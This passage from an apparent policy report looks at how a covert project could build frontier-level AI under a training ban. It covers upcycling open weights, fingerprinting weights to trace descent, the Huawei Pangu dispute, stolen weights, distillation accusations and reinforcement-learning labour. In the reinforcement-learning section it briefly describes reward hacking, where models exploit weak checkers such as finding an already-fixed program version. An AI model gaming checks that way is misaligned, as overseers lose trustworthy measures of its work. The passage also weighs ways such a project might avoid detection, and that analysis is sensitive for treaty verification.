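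A team can also expand a small model into a larger one by upcycling. The team copies a block of each layer several times to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, adds a router and continues training so that the copies become different. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) was an early description of this method. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports training an Nvidia model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion more tokens, with and without expansion. The unexpanded model soon stopped improving, while the expanded one continued to improve and ended with a prediction error 1.1% lower. The paper found upcycling efficient when the additional training uses much less compute than the original pretraining, but left open whether it remains efficient with more.

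Another kind of expansion adds layers. SOLAR-10.7B began as the first 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral 7B with the last 24 stacked on top, so that the middle 16 appeared twice, and was then trained further. Both kinds of expansion save compute, but they require more engineering than ordinary continued pretraining because the team must change the architecture.

### What teams have built on open weights

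The best-documented general model of this kind is INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect trained from the open base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work took two months on 512 H200 chips, including experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $1.5 million.

The team began by training the base model on about 217 billion tokens of worked examples, many of them written by a stronger model. This took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the remaining compute went to reinforcement learning. Senghaas and colleagues don't report how much compute the base model took, but if Zhipu used about as many tokens as Arcee used for Trinity Large, pretraining would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed Ai2 reached with Olmo 3, that would have taken the same 512 chips another three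 months. On this estimate, the open base model saved about 60% of the chip time, plus whatever Zhipu had spent on experiments.

Zhipu had also released its own finished version of the same base model, so the two companies' post-training can be compared directly (scores in per cent):

| Test | Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Zhipu's larger GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 82.0 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
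| LiveCodeBench, programming | 61.5 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.3 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 73.9 | 81.9 | 83.1 |

Prime Intellect ran these tests itself and could use datasets and methods that had appeared since Zhipu's release. Even so, the result shows that outsiders can get better performance from a base model than its makers did. INTELLECT-3 scored lower on all four tests than GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters. But INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when training stopped, so it had not reached its limit.

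Cursor's model shows how far a specialist can go. The table compares Composer 2 with K2.5 and with GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, all run in Cursor's own software:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (not public) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The gain of 25 points on CursorBench overstates the general improvement, because Cursor drew that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same software it used for testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model gained less than one point over the 73.0% that Moonshot had reported for K2.5 using Moonshot's own software. Cursor seems to have nearly closed the gap with the frontier on the tasks it cared about most, and gained less elsewhere.

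Researchers disagree about how much a base model limits what later training can achieve. Some argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If so, training should raise the average score but not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Cursor found that both rose, which is evidence against a hard limit, at least in coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later used the same recipe, again starting from K2.5, to train Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

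Open weights let Cursor compete before it could afford pretraining on a very large scale, but it wanted its own base model once it had the chips. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were training a model from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. The model had at least 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for K2.5. The next month, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

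None of this took a tiny team. Senghaas and colleagues number 22 and Cursor credits 54 people, while Trinity Large had a core team of about twenty. Twenty-two people working full time for two months would put in about 190 person-weeks, close to the invented figure of 155. Both companies also built a lot that a copier could leave out. Prime Intellect wrote and published a new training framework, while Cursor wrote its own low-level chip code and a system for running hundreds of thousands of simulated computers per cluster. Cursor also relied on another company, Fireworks AI, to run the model during reinforcement learning. The published credits therefore don't show that starting from open weights reduces the headcount, though the list of jobs gives good reason to expect it.

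### How weights reveal descent

An inspector who obtained a suspect model could often tell whether someone had pretrained it from scratch or adapted public weights by comparing its weights with those of public models. Pretraining from scratch starts from random weights, and two models with different starting weights store what they learn in different arrangements, even when trained on the same data. Further training usually changes the weights too little to erase the original arrangement.

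The simplest tests measure how closely the parameters of two models match, position by position. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) instead compares mathematical properties of the weights that some kinds of rearrangement don't change. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the parameters of the attention matrices are spread in each layer, then tests how well these values correlate between two models from the first layer to the last.

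Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance. A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Zhang and Goldstein take the tokens that two models share and find the rotation that best carries one model's vectors onto the other's. For unrelated models this rotation looks random. If one model descends from the other, the rotation barely moves anything, or merely reorders the positions. The probability of a match by chance is roughly at most:

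p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here n is the length of each vector, and c measures how close the rotation is to a pure reordering, with a maximum of n. The factor n! accounts for all the reorderings the test could have picked.

They tried this on a small Qwen model with n = 896, after replacing its tokenizer and retraining its token vectors from scratch on 12 billion tokens. The score c was 326, and anything much above 102 would have been significant. The formula puts the probability of such a score arising by chance at about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. That figure isn't literally reliable, because a faulty assumption is far more likely than that, but it does rule out coincidence as a serious explanation.

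On a benchmark of models with known ancestry, Zhang and Goldstein's test classified every pair correctly, the spread test was right 99.6% of the time, and an older method was right 81% of the time. In another trial, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combined several tests and identified the right parent in all 13 cases, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small, so the true miss rate could still be as high as one in five, and the false-match rate could be almost 3%.

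Results on ordinary public models may also overstate how well the tests work. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that earlier fingerprints could wrongly indicate shared descent between models trained on similar data. It proposed a new fingerprint and tested it on models given up to 500 billion further tokens. Deliberate disguise is harder to assess. Zhang and Goldstein found that adding random noise to the weights ruined the model long before it hid the match. But Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim that their own tool can resist every attack.

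Copying a model's outputs leaves no such trace. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), models trained to imitate another model scored about 0.002 on a scale where descendants scored above 0.85. All these tests need the suspect model's weights, so they can help identify a model only after a secret project has come to light.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The best-known use of a descent test led to a dispute that remains unresolved. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that it said it had developed itself. Days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published the analysis by Yoon and colleagues, which found an average correlation of 0.927 between the attention curves of Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had upcycled the Qwen model.

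Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied on 5 July that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

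Someone who claimed to work at Huawei then posted a longer accusation on GitHub, which AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* summarises in English. The anonymous writer alleged that one team had repeatedly presented other companies' models as its own, first Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3, which supposedly became a Huawei model with 718 billion parameters. The writer reported hearing from colleagues that the team trained on dirty data to hide the traces of Qwen. The writer also said that another team had meanwhile struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips and eventually succeeded.

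The correlation is suspicious, particularly since the spread test does well on models of known ancestry. But those models don't include any made by expanding another model, which is the kind of reuse alleged here. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations as high as 0.9 between some Qwen models, which they attribute to shared infrastructure and methods. A similar recipe might explain part of the resemblance.

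Critics also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, as Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. The notice is equally consistent with Huawei's explanation that it reused code. If true, the anonymous account would settle the matter, but nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it, and part of it is hearsay. Zhang and Goldstein reasonably list Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin.

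If the allegation is true, open weights let one team show results quickly while its colleagues spent far more effort on pretraining. An insider would also have exposed a project that its managers wanted to keep quiet. Whether or not the allegation is true, the account gives no reliable team size.

### Stolen weights

There seems to be no public record of anyone continuing to train a frontier model from stolen weights, so the best evidence comes from companies that used others' weights openly. Moonshot said Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor had documentation, Moonshot's consent and a specialist partner, but it still had to do a lot of engineering. In one case, a faster but less exact form of division made its reinforcement learning break down after about a hundred steps.

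A team starting from stolen weights would have less help than one starting from open weights. Open weights come with a configuration file and software that can run them, while a closed model may depend on private code written for one company's clusters. Without that code, the team would have to work out how the model's parts fit together and write software that gives the same results. It would also need people who could train the model further and enough chips to run it, and the model may be larger than any open one. The team might also lack the original data, the practice tasks and the company's internal tests.

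A project that used the stolen model unchanged could skip most of the training work, but as long as developers kept releasing open models, these would catch up within months. After a ban, the project's advantage could last much longer, which would make theft more attractive to a government that wanted to break the agreement.

Theft also requires people, and they know at least part of the secret. Suppose six engineers adapt the model, thirty others took part in the theft or know about it, and each person has a 1% chance of exposing the project. The risk of exposure is then 30%, compared with 18% for twenty people who train from scratch. Both the thirty and the 1% are made up, and intelligence officers may keep secrets better than engineers do. But the victim may notice the theft and look for the culprit, a risk the team avoids by downloading open weights. Stealing weights therefore shifts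 much of the work from engineers to the people who carry out and conceal the theft.

### What released weights mean for a ban

A ban on training cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a government that wanted to keep a copy could hide it on a few disks. Even finding everything built on those weights would be hard. Hugging Face hosted nearly 3 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. Lawful companies are also slow to give up such models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives began questioning Cursor's parent company and Airbnb about Chinese models in April (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). By November, Cursor had promised only to explore phasing them out (Faisal,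 *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

In that sense, released weights set a minimum level of capability that a ban can never remove. Each new open release raises that minimum, so it also depends on when the ban starts.

A ban could still restrict how people use the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, slightly more than the combined memory of the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Smaller models fit easily, and newer chips have more memory, so the cap would mainly limit how many copies people could run. The cap would hinder further training much more. The two months of work on INTELLECT-3 would take more than five years on 16 H100s.

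The capability available from existing weights may also rise after a ban. INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 both improved on what the original developers had released, and an agreement that counted only the new compute in each run would ignore the pretraining behind such models. Negotiators could add the inherited compute to the total or set a lower compute limit for further training of existing models. Neither rule would stop people from finding better ways to use the same weights with little compute.

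How much this matters depends on how far a fixed base model can improve over several years, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could get a first estimate by applying the post-training methods of late 2026 to an open base model from 2024. If the old model came close to current models, a ban on new pretraining would prevent much less than its limits suggest. If it stayed far behind, most of the danger would still come from training runs that a ban could stop.

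## Learning from a stronger model's outputs

A team that starts from an open base model can skip pretraining but still has to do post-training, much of which consists of writing worked examples, making up problems and grading answers. A stronger model can do a good part of this work, and training on its outputs is called distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

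### Two ways to copy a teacher

For each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, software adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. It measures the mismatch at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The training loss is the average of D over all positions and is zero only if the two models assign identical probabilities at every position.

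Suppose the teacher gives "big" a 60% chance of coming next, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%, while the student gives each a third. With natural logarithms, D is 0.20. If training moves the student to 50%, 35% and 15%, D falls to 0.02. From a single position in the text, the student has learned roughly how likely all three words are.

In the other form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, just as it would on text written by people. The loss at each position is −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. If that token is "large", the student learns only to make "large" more likely. The average of this loss differs from D by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so with enough text the student moves towards the same probabilities, though it needs more text to reach them.

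The choice between matching a teacher model's probabilities and training on its text depends mostly on access. Matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights, and it is simplest if both models split text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text. Strictly speaking, as Epoch AI points out, only probability matching is distillation, but most people now use the word for both methods.

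### The work a teacher replaces

A teacher can take over several kinds of work, though people still have to supervise each of them:

| What the teacher does | Work it replaces | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Writes worked solutions | Writing examples and step-by-step reasoning | Choosing the questions and removing wrong solutions |
| Grades the student's answers | Rating answers by hand | Deciding what a good answer is and checking the grades |
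| Writes problems and tests | Designing practice tasks | Making sure the student cannot cheat the tests |
| Supplies its probabilities | Scoring each step of an attempt | Running a large teacher alongside the student |

Grading can involve a lot of labour. For R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, DeepSeek wanted a model to score how helpful an answer was. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. A person who spent five minutes on each of those pairs would need about 140 working weeks.

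Closed models can do the same jobs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks along with their solutions and tests.

The effect on the core team is smaller than you might expect from these numbers. In the earlier invented example, a team starting from an open base model had 155 person-weeks of work, of which 75 were post-training. Suppose 45 of those 75 went to examples, tasks and grading, and a teacher cut that to 15. The total would fall to 125, and a team with six months would need five people instead of six. A teacher mostly replaces annotators and problem writers outside the core team, and these people often don't need to know what the project is for.

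### DeepSeek's students

The best-known evidence that distillation works came with R1. DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, then used about 800,000 examples, largely written by R1, to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. Epoch estimates that the examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total, which is less than a three-thousandth of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A person writing a thousand words an hour would need about 1,500 years of full-time work to write that much.

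Epoch's comparison of R1 with the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
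| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came fairly close to the teacher, although R1 has about twenty times as many parameters (671 billion in total). GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The largest student, with 32B parameters, kept 80% of the teacher's advantage over guessing, and the smallest, with 1.5B, kept 19%. The MATH scores show little of this difference because the test is easier.

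*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also tried to train small models directly with reinforcement learning, but the distilled students did better. A team that wants a small reasoning model can therefore skip reinforcement learning, a difficult stage of training, if someone else has already put a larger model through it.

Text alone was enough for these results. Epoch describes the students as having learned from R1's probabilities, but this seems to be a mistake, since the R1 paper describes ordinary training on the 800,000 examples, with two or three passes through them. Three passes with the largest student take:

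3 × 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty would start requiring approval. The 16 H100s that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities could complete the training in about four days if they ran at a good speed. These figures exclude the compute used to train R1 and Alibaba's base model.

### Results from 2026

Newer experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on the task. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports one of the most favourable results, using a method meant to stop small models from getting stuck partway through a task. A Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters scored 70.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, while its teacher scored 71.0%. Across eight students, the method raised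 scores by an average of 29.2 points on the kinds of task used in training and 18.5 points on others. Most of this gain came from ordinary training on the teacher's text, which accounted for 24.5 and 13.6 of those points.

The gains were less even in *The Distillation Game* (2026), which used text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. On the harder MATH problems, the score rose from 1% to 11% with final answers alone, and to between 12% and 16% with the teachers' reasoning. Part of the jump on GSM8K may come from learning to present answers properly, since the untuned model got almost nothing right.

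In the same experiments, the student learned less from summaries of a teacher's reasoning than from the full reasoning. This supports one defence that providers use. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

For coding agents, the two forms of distillation gave opposite results in *SWE-OPD* (2026). The student was Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba had already trained to code well, and the teacher was the larger Qwen3.6-27B. In one method, the student learned from the teacher's complete solutions. In another, the student attempted each task itself, and the software compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every point along the way. The training set had about 5,000 tasks. The table gives the share of test tasks solved, in per cent:

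| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| On the teacher's solutions | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On the student's attempts, matching the teacher's probabilities | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |

The differences are small but in the same direction on all three tests. A likely explanation is that a student model working alone makes mistakes the teacher would not, and then reaches situations that never appear in the teacher's solutions. This is one reason imitation alone rarely produces a fully capable agent.

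The better method is harder to use. It reverses the roles of p and q in the formula for D, which penalises the student for text to which the teacher assigns a low probability. With GLM-4.5-Air as the student and GLM-5.2 as the teacher, training with this loss collapsed. A small team would need someone who could recognise the failure and try a different loss. The team would also need the teacher's probabilities, which a closed model seldom provides.

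### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch judged that distillation could cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability across many subjects several-fold, and by far more for a narrow skill. It based the narrow estimate on DeepSeek's distilled models. Matching their MATH scores without distillation would take hundreds of times as much pretraining compute, or more, but matching their GPQA scores would take only several times as much.

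The evidence for the broad estimate is weaker. Olmo 3 performed well for its size after training on a sixth of the usual amount of text, but distillation was only one of several reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they imitate, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch calls the evidence patchy and presents its conclusion as a weak guess.

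Epoch also gives reasons to expect less in practice. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may tune distilled models to well-known benchmarks, which makes them look better than they are. The mini models also often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Companies can also keep their strongest models from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available.

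Even a modest saving from distillation would matter for a treaty. If it cut the compute for a model like DeepSeek-V3 to a third, the run would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than the draft's limit. The run would also be shorter, but it would still need as many people on the rota.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, aimed mainly at reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished ones. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

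The scale varied enormously between companies. Nathan Lambert has suggested that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, which gives a rough idea of how much text each could have collected:

| Company | Period | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Up to February | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
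| MiniMax | Up to February | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The last column probably overstates the amount of useful training text, because exchanges can repeat earlier material, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Still, most of these totals are far above the 4 billion tokens that were enough for the models distilled from R1. Lambert thought the amount MiniMax could have collected would meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

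In a joint advisory in September, three American agencies went further, with the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including in the United States, used distillation, which it called a neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In June, the same newspaper asked Alibaba about an earlier accusation but received no response before publication, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

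Some of the criticism came from outside China's government. After American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Anthropic's technology, researchers cited a lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In a joint letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others warned policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised access to data (Caixin Global, 2026).

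The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since the original V3 and R1 could not have been trained on outputs from either model. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, but Anthropic mentions Opus and not Fable in its own account of Moonshot's campaign.

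Anthropic's counts are more specific, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records. Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much the data improved any model. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. The data probably helped with coding and tool use, where the companies concentrated their queries. The claim that it was the core of their strategy goes beyond the public evidence, especially for companies that also pretrained very large models and designed new architectures. A laboratory could test the claim by post-training the same open base model twice, once with a closed teacher's text and once without.

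### Records left with the provider

A company that sells access to a model can learn a lot about who is copying it. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Within 24 hours of launching a new model, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its queries to that model.

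An inspector could use such records to learn who worked on a project, when, and which skills they wanted the model to have. The records would exist before there were finished weights to examine. They could also help confirm a whistleblower's account, since the provider could check whether the people named had sent those requests on those dates.

Provider records have gaps, and nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. SenseTime, another of the companies Anthropic accused, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so an investigator would need the sellers' records too. The American agencies recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see, because each may hold only part of the evidence.

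For a secret project, the risk of exposure from using a closed teacher could easily outweigh the benefit of a smaller team. Suppose the teacher reduces the team from six people to five, and each person has a made-up 1% chance of exposing the project. The risk from insiders falls from about 6% to 5%. But if the provider has a 10% chance of noticing the queries and working out their purpose, the total risk rises to about 14%.

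An open-weight teacher avoids this problem because the team can run it on its own chips, where no provider sees the queries. Generating the text need not take long. If 16 H100s could produce 5,000 tokens per second from a model like R1, they would generate 4 billion tokens in about nine days.

A model's writing may offer a clue to which other model's outputs it was trained on. Researchers sometimes compare the words and phrases that models overuse, and these comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on text by OpenAI's models to text by Google's Gemini. Epoch is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves. A model can also pick up another model's phrasing from ordinary web pages, and the method requires samples of the suspected model's output, which a secret project would not publish.

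An agreement could require providers to record queries to closed models and let inspectors search those records, but this would do little to stop a team trying only to match the best open models, because it could use one of them as its teacher. A closed teacher is more useful to a project that wants to go further, particularly on long tasks, where open models trail the most, though copying text also seems to work least well on those tasks.

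## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Training on a stronger model's text, known as distillation, seems to help least with long tasks, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets it practise that. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully replace reinforcement learning, so laboratories trying to catch up will probably still have to build practice tasks and run this training themselves.

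*T1* (2026) describes a model that works by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The model initially completed 20.0% of a set of hard terminal tasks, and training on worked examples raised this to 28.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 38.0%.

Cursor's results suggested that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do things it could not do before. *KARL* (2026) reports similar evidence for a model that searches documents to answer questions. After each round of training, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once, however many attempts it had. It also learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts, even though the researchers had left those problems out of the training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time.

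### One training step

Each task has an instruction, an environment (the software the model can act on), and a checker that scores the result. For a bug-fixing task, the instruction describes the bug, and the environment might be an isolated copy of the program with tools for editing and running it. The checker runs the program's tests.

The model attempts the same task several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. The checker scores them, and the training software works out how each one compares with the rest of its group:

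A = (r − m) / s

A is the attempt's advantage, r is its score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose one of four attempts passes and the other three fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives:

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
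| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempt 1 more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It usually limits the size of each update. A successful attempt may contain useless steps, and the update makes those more likely too, but over thousands of tasks useful steps appear more often in successful attempts.

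If all four attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. When each attempt has a chance p of success and there are G attempts, the probability of a wasted group is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 92% with four attempts, 52% with 32 and 27% with 64. Large groups of attempts make hard tasks usable but require far more computing. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several wanted a task to produce at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

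### Where the labour lies

A serious run needs thousands of tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the price of a practice copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) obtained 13,565 terminal tasks more cheaply by having AI models write them. At the prices from the interviews, that many tasks would have cost between $2.7 million and $27 million, and a person who could build and test one a day would need about 50 years to make them.

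AI-written tasks are often faulty. When Ivison and colleagues had another model review their tasks, it flagged 76.4% for checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. The model then rewrote the faulty tasks where it could. Other tasks are impossible to complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that a model could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in freshly generated web environments, though automatic repair raised this to 90.7% within three rounds. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the task's tests. This removes broken tasks but not those with weak checkers, because a checker that accepts everything also accepts the reference solution.

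Models can learn to exploit weak checkers, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In a bug-fixing task, for example, a model may find a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Training makes the trick more common because it earned a high score. Someone has to read the model's attempts, spot the trick and repair the checker. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

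The team also has to run generation and training at the same time. Each update should use recent attempts, so part of the cluster produces attempts while the rest adjusts the weights. Ivison and colleagues used six servers for generation and two for training. In each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, and each attempt could involve up to 64 commands on an isolated computer. Generation and training run on different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences can make training unstable, so Ivison and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer and ignored tokens whose two probabilities differed too much.

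Opinions differ on which of these jobs holds teams back most. In the interviews, a founder who sells environments named quality control. A.Team's *How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap* says it is usually infrastructure engineering, but A.Team supplies engineers. The academic team on OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that sells neither environments nor engineering services, also described engineering as a central challenge. Both jobs need skilled people. An outside company can do much of the quality control, but whoever runs the training has to be on the core team.

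### What a team can buy or download

Much of the material needed for reinforcement learning is free. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes Nvidia's release of its training software and a large collection of environments, and academic groups have released their own.

| Part | Free to download | For sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and checkers | Tmax's 13,565 tasks, SWE-Smith's 59,000 coding tasks, Nvidia's NeMo Gym, Prime Intellect's environment hub | Specialist startups such as Mechanize |
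| People to write and check tasks | None | Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Turing |
| Training software | Nvidia's NeMo RL, Ai2's open-instruct, SkyRL | Not needed |
| Isolated computers for the attempts | Apptainer, on the team's own servers | Daytona |

Barber and Denain report that some laboratories build tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A supplier that writes thousands of tasks for a secret project would know which skills the customer wanted, and its staff would be unwitting helpers who might work out why. The project could avoid adding these people by downloading existing tasks.

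### How far open recipes reach

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough open attempts to train a model for many kinds of agent work. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of another model carrying out tasks. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, from 7.5% to 26.2%, and its average across seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%.

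The strongest models of the time scored far higher. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.4, which was already available in March, had scored 66.5% and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 47.3%. Cursor used different software to connect the models to the tasks, which can change scores considerably. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, cites an audit in which changing this software lowered OpenAI models' scores by up to 29.9 points, mainly because of time limits. A difference that large would still not explain the whole 40-point gap to GPT-5.4.

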